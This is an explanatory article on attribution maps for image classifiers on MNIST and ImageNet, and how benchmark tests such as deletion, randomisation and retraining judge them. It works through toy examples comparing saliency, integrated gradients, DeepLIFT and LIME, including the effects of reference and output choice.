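# Interpretability methods for image classifiers on MNIST and ImageNet: which explanations survive simple benchmark tests

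## Digit and photo classifiers, attribution maps and how a map can be tested

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, often millions of numbers, through many small corrections on labelled pictures, so nobody writes down a rule for telling a 3 from an 8. Attribution methods try to explain part of how the classifier reaches its output. Each method takes a classifier, one image and one class, and returns an attribution map, an array of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output for that class. Software usually draws the map as colours over the picture.

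Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and the maps often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Anyone relying on a map therefore needs a way to tell good methods from bad ones. Much of the work on that problem uses two image collections, MNIST and ImageNet.

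### The two datasets and their usual networks

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, pale on a black background, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to their writers, US Census Bureau employees and high school students. The dataset's makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it by its centre of gravity in a 28 by 28 frame. Each image therefore has 784 grey values, at least 384 of which lie outside the box and are black. The task is easy by present standards. Yadav and Bottou trained a variant of LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, that misclassified about 0.8% of the test digits.

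The black background makes MNIST convenient for testing explanations. Painting a stroke black removes the ink and leaves an image that could still be a digit. Photographs have no colour that can be used to remove features in this way.

In attribution papers, "ImageNet" nearly always means the thousand-class subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,281,167 training photos, 50,000 validation photos and 100,000 test photos. The organisers collected them from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to verify them. Every photo has exactly one label, whatever else is in the picture. The classes include 120 dog breeds, so some of the distinctions are fine. In the average class, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image, so a network might also learn from background such as grass, water and sky. The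 validation photos come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew tightly around each labelled object.

Convolutional networks suit both datasets. They slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Between filter layers, the network sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and often shrinks the grids by pooling neighbouring values. The final layers combine the resulting values into one score per class. A very small network is enough for MNIST. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses one with a layer of 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and a layer of 64 filters of the same size, each followed by pooling, then a layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs.

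ImageNet needs much deeper networks, often from one of two families. Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side within each block. The Inception v3 model used by Adebayo and colleagues has the right label among its top five predictions for 93.9% of test photos. Residual networks, or ResNets, add each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction, which makes very deep networks trainable. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. The deepest has a top-five error of 5.71% when its predictions are averaged over ten crops of each photo. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues used the 50-layer version in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where its top prediction was right for 76.68% of photos.

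*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses both MNIST and ImageNet. Its ImageNet inputs measure 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, which is 192 times the 784 grey values in an MNIST digit. A result that holds on MNIST need not hold on images this much larger.

These networks are old, but ImageNet is still in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses it in experiments with vision transformers, which cut a photo into square patches and process them together instead of sliding filters over the photo.

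### Logits, gradients and reference inputs

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes. Attribution papers often explain the logit rather than the probability, as Gevaert and colleagues do, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose an image of a 3 has a logit of 8 for "3", 5 for "8" and 0 for the other eight digits. The probability of "3" is then about 95%. If someone alters a few pixels so that only the logit for "8" changes, falling to 2, the probability of "3" rises to about 99.5%, although the evidence for a 3, as measured by its logit, is unchanged.

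The gradient is the simplest thing to compute from a logit. For each pixel, it is the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel's value, or the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. Shown as a picture, the gradient is called a saliency map, the oldest kind of attribution map. A colour photo has three values per pixel, so its gradient does too, and the researcher has to combine them, for instance by averaging.

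A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to the score. For example, a toy classifier might score two-pixel images as 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂. If the first pixel is white (value 1) and the second is black (value 0), the gradient is (2, 5), which ranks the second pixel higher. But the score is 2, and all of it comes from the first pixel.

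Contributions can only be calculated relative to a reference input, an image that stands for "no information" and that many papers call the baseline. In the toy case, the contributions are 2 and 0 with an all-black reference, and 0 and −5 with an all-white one. Both results are arithmetically correct and satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers answer different questions when they use different references, and that dependence on the reference is a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the choice or presents one result as canonical.

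A black reference image is a natural choice for MNIST but an awkward one for photos, because black may be part of the object, and pixels that already match the reference tend to get little attribution. Common alternatives are the average colour of the dataset and a blurred copy of the photo. *Learn to Rank* averages the results in its tables over black, mean and blurred references, so they don't depend on only one of them.

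### Why nobody can simply check a map

We can easily check a classifier by comparing its labels with the true ones, but we have no true attribution map to compare with the one a method produces. Hooker and colleagues point out that if we already knew which pixels mattered to the network, we wouldn't need a method for estimating them.

Adebayo and colleagues give a good reason to distrust judging a map by whether it looks sensible. They compared the maps of several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical formula that highlights sharp changes of brightness without using a classifier or training data. The pictures were strikingly similar. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird" even when no network was involved in producing it.

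Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that a viewer of an attribution map confuses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They write about language models, but the same argument applies to image classifiers.

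An explanation can help people in practice without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though everything highlighted was irrelevant to the model.

A map can be scored by how much of it falls inside the bounding box around the labelled object. ImageNet provides these boxes and the measurement is objective, but it can favour an unfaithful map. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly, while a map that traced the hull would score well. Sarpong and Commey likewise criticise this whole family of scores because the box reflects what a person thinks should matter.

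### What the classifier uses and what the data contain

The word "important" is also ambiguous. It can mean that this particular classifier uses the pixel, or that the pixel carries information about the class, whether or not the classifier uses it. Gevaert and colleagues call these model-centric and data-centric attribution. The two can differ, since a network can ignore informative pixels, and an overfitted one can rely on pixels that carry no real information.

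The pixels a classifier uses can differ from the pixels that carry information about its output. For example, two pixels might always be equal, both black or both white, while the classifier reads only the first. Changing the second pixel alone never changes the output, so its score should be zero if the map is meant to show what the classifier uses. But either pixel predicts the output perfectly. If the map is meant to show where the information lies, one standard method, which averages over the order in which the pixels become known, gives each pixel half the credit.

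In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health records from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years. Its inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but they deliberately left out body mass index. A calculation that breaks the correlations between features correctly gave body mass index no importance, since the model never received it. A calculation that keeps them gave it some importance, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs.

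Chen and colleagues consider both answers legitimate, for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's own model responded to. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one fitted model and wants credit spread over every informative gene. Chen and colleagues think that an explanation should be true to the model for most uses. That seems right for attribution maps too, because people offer them as accounts of one network's decision.

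Many pixels in photos and digits nearly duplicate their neighbours, so a network may use only some of the pixels that could identify an image. Suppose a network identifies a 7 from its top bar alone, although the slanted stroke would have been enough. A faithful map marks the bar. If a tester removes the bar from every image and trains a new network, that network can learn to use the stroke instead. Accuracy may then hardly fall, and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues, who proposed retraining as a test, acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Gevaert and colleagues left the test out of their benchmark for that reason.

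### The tests, and what it means to survive one

Researchers have no correct attribution map to compare against, so they test for effects that a correct map should predict. A deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the class score falls. An insertion test adds the top-ranked pixels first to a blank or blurred image and records how fast the score rises. A variant for MNIST erases the pixels that, according to the map, favour one digit over another and checks whether the classifier's output moves to the second digit.

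All of these feed the network pictures unlike any it trained on, a problem known as distribution shift, and the network's score may drop for that reason alone. The fill colour also matters. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour, so that the fill differs from the black reference input that some of the methods use.

Retraining tests deal with the shift by training a fresh network on the altered images before measuring accuracy. Randomisation tests replace the network's learned weights, or the labels it trained on, with random ones and check that the map changes. Planted-answer tests use images or networks built so that the relevant pixels are known in advance. *AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that building the images is not enough, because a network can label every image correctly and still rely on something other than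 the planted feature.

To survive a deletion or retraining test, a method has to beat a control, which is a ranking of pixels that ignores the classifier. Hooker and colleagues use two controls, random scores and the Sobel edge detector, and treat their results as the minimum that any method worth using should exceed. A randomisation test may have no control to beat, and a method survives if the test doesn't rule it out. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to reject methods for particular tasks.

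Passing a weight-randomisation test or satisfying completeness does not show that a map is correct. If a method passes the test, we can add a final step that moves every score to a different pixel, using the same fixed shuffle each time. The new maps are useless as explanations, but the method still passes because the shuffle does not change the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised networks. If the original method satisfied completeness, the new one does too, because shuffling the scores does not change their sum.

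A deletion test would catch that trick, but it has gaps of its own. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a map could exaggerate the top pixel's score a hundredfold and get the same result. Gevaert and colleagues also stop deleting at 15% of the pixels, to limit distribution shift, so their test doesn't check the order of the rest. Benchmark results are also averages over many images, so a method that beats random scores on average may still be badly wrong about a particular photo.

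Jacovi and Goldberg think it is inherently easier to show that an explanation method is unfaithful than to show that it is faithful, since one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness but a proof might have to cover every possible input. Because any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, they expect a determined tester to eventually find a counterexample for every method. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and work out how much faithfulness each use requires.

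## How saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compute a map

Saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all start from one output of the network and work backwards to the pixels. They differ mainly in how they treat the network's bends, the points where a ReLU switches on or off. A classifier with two pixels and one bend is enough to make them disagree:

*y* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

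The output is the sum of the two pixels' brightnesses, capped at 1. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as *h* = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) followed by *y* = 1 − *h*. Suppose the image has two white pixels, (1, 1), and the reference input is black, (0, 0). The output is 1 for the image and 0 for the reference. Both pixels affect the output in the same way, so attributing 0.5 to each seems natural. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this function to illustrate saturation, where an output no longer responds to small changes in the inputs that produced it.

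### Gradient and gradient times input

Saliency is the plain gradient of the output *F* at the image *x*:

*A*ᵢ = ∂*F*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

A saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no reference input. For colour photos, the original version keeps the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't separate pixels that raise the score from those that lower it.

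For the capped sum at (1, 1), the pixels add up to 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change to either pixel leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are 0 and the map is blank. Blacking out one pixel at a time doesn't help, because the other pixel alone keeps the output at 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

*A*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*F*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the image stays constant, so it is exact for a linear classifier. For the capped sum, the slope at the image is 0, so both pixels again get 0.

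The estimate can also be far too large. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(*x* − 10) has an output and a gradient of 0 at *x* = 9.9, so the input gets no credit. At *x* = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the input gets a credit of 10.1. The map leaves out the −10 contributed by the bias, the constant inside the unit.

Multiplying a map by the pixel values tends to make it look sharper. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photo itself. They give a better reason to multiply, which is that the product estimates a contribution relative to a reference of zero.

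The colour that zero represents depends on how the user encodes the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is black. Ancona and colleagues scale MNIST from −1 to 1, so their zero is mid-grey and the black background can receive credit. Two people who encode the same digits differently can therefore get different maps from equivalent classifiers.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient fails on the capped sum because it describes the function only at the image itself. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient over all the images on a straight line from the reference *r* to the image *x*:

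*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in. With a black reference, the intermediate images are dimmed copies of the photo.

For the capped sum, the intermediate images are (α, α) and the output is min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each averages 0.5. Each pixel differs from the reference by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

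Large networks saturate in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an Inception V4 network along the path from the reference to an ImageNet photo. The output for the correct class rises at small values of α and then flattens, so most of the attribution comes from images close to the reference.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, and the proof is short. Let *g*(α) = *F*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule, its derivative is

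*g*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*))/∂*x*ᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*r*) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The derivative has to exist at almost every point of the path, so a few isolated bends don't affect the result.

Software replaces the integral with an average over *m* points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with *F*(*x*) − *F*(*r*), and using more steps if the two differ much.

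With five steps on the capped sum (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only the first two points lie on the slope. Each pixel therefore gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. The check covers only the total, so it misses errors at individual pixels that cancel each other.

The extra passes are practical for single images. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured about one second per photo for 200 steps on an Nvidia B200 processor, handling one photo at a time.

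### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their formula by stating properties that a method ought to have. They distrusted tests that alter images, because they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the method, the network or the alteration. Besides completeness, they want:

- sensitivity: if the image and the reference differ in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a non-zero score;
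- dummy: a pixel that the function does not depend on gets zero;
- linearity: the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps;
- implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for every possible input get equal maps;
- symmetry preservation: two pixels get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the image and in the reference.

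Integrated gradients has all of these properties. Sensitivity follows from completeness, since if the input and the reference differ in only one pixel, that pixel's attribution must equal the whole change in output. The plain gradient does not satisfy sensitivity. For example, the function min(1, *x*) rises from 0 at the reference *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 2, but its gradient at *x* = 2 is 0.

More than one method can satisfy all the axioms. Curved paths from the reference to the image also give completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. They acknowledge, however, that an average over several paths can satisfy every axiom. Shapley values, which the next section explains, are such an average and can give different scores. The axioms also leave the choice of reference open. Wang and colleagues describe such axioms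 as necessary and desirable but perhaps insufficient to produce a useful explanation, which seems fair.

### DeepLIFT's multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference at the pixels and at every unit of the network. It runs the network on both and records each unit's activation. The difference between the two activations of a unit *x* is Δ*x*. DeepLIFT then divides the change in the output among the inputs so that the shares satisfy completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

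The calculation uses multipliers. If *C* is the share of Δ*y* that DeepLIFT credits to Δ*x*, the multiplier from *x* to *y* is *m* = *C*/Δ*x*. This resembles a derivative, except that it covers a finite step. Multipliers also have a chain rule. To get from a pixel *x* to an output *y* through hidden units *h*ⱼ, multiply along each route and add the results:

*m*(*x*→*y*) = Σⱼ *m*(*x*→*h*ⱼ) × *m*(*h*ⱼ→*y*)

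One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers for all the pixels. Multiplying each by the pixel's own difference from the reference gives the map.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If *z* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the multiplier for *x*ᵢ is its weight *w*ᵢ. The bias *b* has the same value for the image and the reference, so it cancels and gets no credit.

The Rescale rule covers units with one input, such as a ReLU. The multiplier is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. When the input has hardly changed, the program uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

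In the capped sum, the ReLU's input is *z* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. From the reference to the image, *z* falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output *h* falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The weights from each pixel to *z* and from *h* to *y* are all −1, so the chain rule gives −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. Each pixel changes by 1, so it gets 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. The Rescale rule also removes the jump in the attribution for ReLU(*x* − 10). With a reference of 0, the input gets 0.1 at *x* = 10.1.

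Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with each ReLU's slope at the image replaced by its average slope between the reference and the image. Programmers can implement it by overriding a few derivatives. In their experiments, Rescale usually approximated integrated gradients well with much less computation.

But averaging slopes unit by unit is different from averaging the gradient of the whole network, because the chain rule for derivatives does not hold for averages. Rescale therefore fails implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two networks:

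*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The networks *f* and *g* could give different outputs only when *x*₁ is below 1, but both give 0 there, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Rescale gives 1.5 and −0.5 for *f*, but 2 and −1 for *g*. Training could produce either network, and someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels has no reason to prefer one set of scores over the other. This is a fault in Rescale, but it is mild in this example because the signs and the order of the pixels stay the same.

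Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale also loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, and they advise against using Rescale there. They tested recurrent networks, but the attention layers of vision transformers also multiply activations, so the same caution applies.

Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, cause another problem because they have more than one input. DeepLIFT's public software used the ordinary gradient for them. Suppose a pool receives (0, 1) for the reference and (2, 1) for the image. Its output rises by only 1, from 1 to 2, but using the gradient gives the first input a contribution of 2, its whole change. Shrikumar and colleagues list how to handle these layers as an open question.

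### When both pixels are necessary

Integrated gradients and Rescale give the same answer for the capped sum. They also give the same answer for min(*x*₁, *x*₂), but that answer is easier to dispute. For the image (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image.

The images along the straight path are (α, 3α). The first pixel is always smaller, so the gradient is always (1, 0), and integrated gradients assigns 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second.

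A network can compute the minimum as *x*₁ − *h*, with *h* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 0 and no credit passes through the ReLU. The first pixel gets the full credit of 1 through its direct connection, even though the output would be 0 if the second pixel were black.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It splits the change in a ReLU's input *z* into a positive part Δ*z*⁺, from everything that pushes it up, and a negative part Δ*z*⁻, from everything that pushes it down. It then calculates the effect of the positive part twice, once without the negative part and once after adding it, and takes the average. If *f* is the ReLU and *z*⁰ its input for the reference, the formula is

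Δ*h*⁺ = ½[*f*(*z*⁰ + Δ*z*⁺) − *f*(*z*⁰)] + ½[*f*(*z*⁰ + Δ*z*⁻ + Δ*z*⁺) − *f*(*z*⁰ + Δ*z*⁻)]

Exchanging the signs gives the formula for Δ*h*⁻. Dividing each result by the matching part of the input gives two separate multipliers.

For the minimum, *z*⁰ = 0, the first pixel contributes Δ*z*⁺ = 1 and the second contributes Δ*z*⁻ = −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, while adding it after the negative part has no effect, so its average effect is Δ*h*⁺ = 0.5. The negative part has no effect when added first but lowers the output from 1 to 0 when added second, so Δ*h*⁻ = −0.5. Since the network subtracts *h*, the first pixel gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second also gets 0.5. The table lists these answers with the computation each method requires.

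| Method | min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1) | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, *m* steps | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | *m* forward, *m* backward |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

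Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to credit only one input when both are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues, comparing integrated gradients with Shapley values on the same function, call the preference somewhat subjective, because the smaller input is the critical one. The better way to assign credit depends on what the map is for. Raising the output slightly requires brightening the first pixel, since brightening the second has no effect. But blacking out either pixel erases the evidence, so an equal split is better suited to deletion tests, which erase pixels.

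However, a map can't always predict the effect of every deletion. In the capped sum, blacking out either pixel alone changes nothing, so each pixel would need a score of 0. But blacking out both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores would need to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study can match the effect of removing every possible set of pixels only if the network behaves linearly.

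They also show the conflict on an MNIST digit, ranking its pixels with integrated gradients and with a simple method that blanks one pixel at a time. When they removed pixels in ranked order, the one-at-a-time ranking changed the output faster over the first few pixels, but the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect from about 20 pixels onwards.

RevealCancel can assign importance to noise. If a ReLU stays off for both the reference and the image, its inputs may be noise. Rescale then assigns them no importance, but RevealCancel may assign importance to their positive and negative parts. On a DNA classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

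### When the methods give the same map

The proofs of Ancona and colleagues imply that gradient times input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give identical maps when the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs, it has no biases, and the reference is numerically zero. Every hidden unit is then 0 for the reference. The average slope of a ReLU between 0 and a positive input is 1, and between 0 and a negative input it is 0. These slopes equal the ReLU's derivatives at those inputs, so replacing the derivatives with average slopes, as Rescale does, changes nothing.

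Integrated gradients also gives the same map under these conditions. Without biases, halving every pixel value halves every activation, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path and the gradient stays constant.

The two small functions illustrate this. The network for the minimum has no biases, and all three methods give 1 and 0. The network for the capped sum needs a bias of 1, and gradient times input gives a different result from the other two methods. Trained networks usually have biases, so these methods often produce similar maps but are not guaranteed to. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the score back layer by layer, also reduces to gradient times input in its basic form on ReLU networks, even with biases. Agreement among these methods is therefore weak evidence that a map is right, since they may be doing nearly the same calculation.

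### Choosing the reference

Integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ. If the reference and the pixel are both black, that factor is 0, and the pixel gets no credit however much the network relies on it. DeepLIFT has the same factor. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no attribution.

Pixels that match the reference get a score of 0, so changing to another constant colour only moves the problem to pixels of that colour. The defence of these zero scores is that matching pixels represent missing information. This argument works better for MNIST than for a photo of a black whale, but even in MNIST the background can matter. The gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, yet a black reference gives them a score of 0.

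Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference with a score near zero and no visible signal. They recommend black for object recognition, while noting that an image of random noise also qualifies. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance reference sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value. Every pixel can then get credit, but the reference contains a lot of information about the photo, so it hardly represents missing information.
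- A blurred copy looks like a photo with the details missing. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring, so the map favours edges and fine texture.
- Random noise, either uniform or centred on the photo's own values, has no single neglected colour. A random pixel may still land close to the true value, which leaves speckles in the map.
- An average over many references evens out such accidents. The method of expected gradients draws a new reference and a new point on the path for each sample, so it replaces both averages with a single one.

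Averaging over reference images still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) warns that when the references are training photos, the method often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) avoids a separate reference by fading from a blurred version of the photo to the sharp one, but using blur is still a choice about how to represent "no information".

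The choice of reference has a large effect on benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photos with a ResNet-18, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score so that higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. A single score for integrated gradients may therefore depend as much on the reference as on the method.

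### Choosing the output

For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the logit *x*₁ + *x*₂ into a probability. At the reference (0, 0), the probability is 0.5. At (100, 0) it is practically 1, and the first input contributes 0.5. At (100, 100) it is still practically 1, but the two inputs share the increase, so each contributes only 0.25. The first input contributes 100 to the logit in both cases.

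A map computed from a class's logit gives credit to a pixel that raises all the logits equally, even though that pixel doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the pixel's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class being explained.

Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for outputs between 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues also explain the probability. When Kim and colleagues switched their variant of integrated gradients to the logit, its score fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. This is limited evidence for using probabilities, because the score tracks the network's confidence in the class and may therefore be higher for maps that explain the probability.

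### Repairs to the path and averages over noise

Recent variants of integrated gradients mostly address noise. Kim and colleagues argue that the straight path adds outlines and fine texture at the same rate, and that the texture causes erratic gradients that show up in the map. Their variant adds the large structures first. With a zero reference, it scored 0.345 on the 500 photos, against 0.156 for the ordinary method. Much of that gap comes from the reference, since ordinary integrated gradients reached 0.304 with a blurred one. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to reduce both noisy gradients and dependence on the reference by sampling references along the path, and proves that this is equivalent to weighting the points of the usual path unequally.

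*SmoothGrad* (2017) makes gradient maps less noisy by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Each noisy copy requires one forward and one backward pass, and users can smooth integrated gradients or other gradient methods in the same way. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. The SmoothGrad-Squared map equals the VarGrad map plus the square of the SmoothGrad map, so it combines a pixel's average gradient with how much that gradient fluctuates. Neither variant keeps the sign. Smoothing alone doesn't fix saturation. For the capped sum at (1, 1) with 20% noise, only about one copy in 5,000 would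 fall below the cap and have a non-zero gradient.

Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM appear in many of the later tests. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass so that a ReLU blocks the signal if its input was negative in the forward pass or if the signal coming back is negative. The maps look clean but can miss evidence against a class. In the network *f* above, the second pixel always gets 0, although brightening it can lower the output. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each filter *k* produces a coarse grid of activations *A*ₖ. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight *w*ₖ, then computes ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ). In a ResNet-50 the result is a 7 by 7 grid, which software enlarges to cover the photo, so Grad-CAM can indicate a region but cannot rank the pixels inside it. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by the Guided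 Backpropagation map to recover fine detail, so it is also affected by the blocking of negative signals.

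## How LIME and SHAP compute a map

LIME and Kernel SHAP hide parts of the image, run the classifier on the altered copies and score each part by how the output changes. They don't use the network's internals, so they work for any classifier, even one without a useful gradient. But they need many runs, and the user has to choose what replaces the hidden parts. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are faster because they use the network's internals.

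### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates the classifier around one image with a linear model. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the steps of the public software:

1. Cut the image into *d* superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An ImageNet photo usually gives between 50 and 100.
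2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, switch every superpixel off with probability ½ by painting it over with a fill colour.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output for the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the fewer superpixels are off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are on. Its slopes are the scores, and every pixel takes the score of its superpixel.

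In symbols, a copy is a list *z* of ones (on) and zeros (off), and the linear model is *g*(*z*) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ*z*ⱼ. If *F*(*z*) is the classifier's output for the copy and π(*z*) is the copy's weight, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × [*F*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the copies and Ω is a penalty for complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* superpixels to have a non-zero slope. Finding the best *K* exactly is impractical, so they select them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak slopes to zero, and then refit the selected slopes by least squares. The default version that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks the slopes without removing any. Users then usually display only the five superpixels with the highest positive scores.

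In one example, an Inception network labelled a photo of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". With *K* = 10, the map for that label included the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was behaving reasonably despite its mistake. That inference relies on the map looking plausible. They also suggest a better check on faithfulness, which is to measure how well the linear model predicts the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. They acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned photos "retro".

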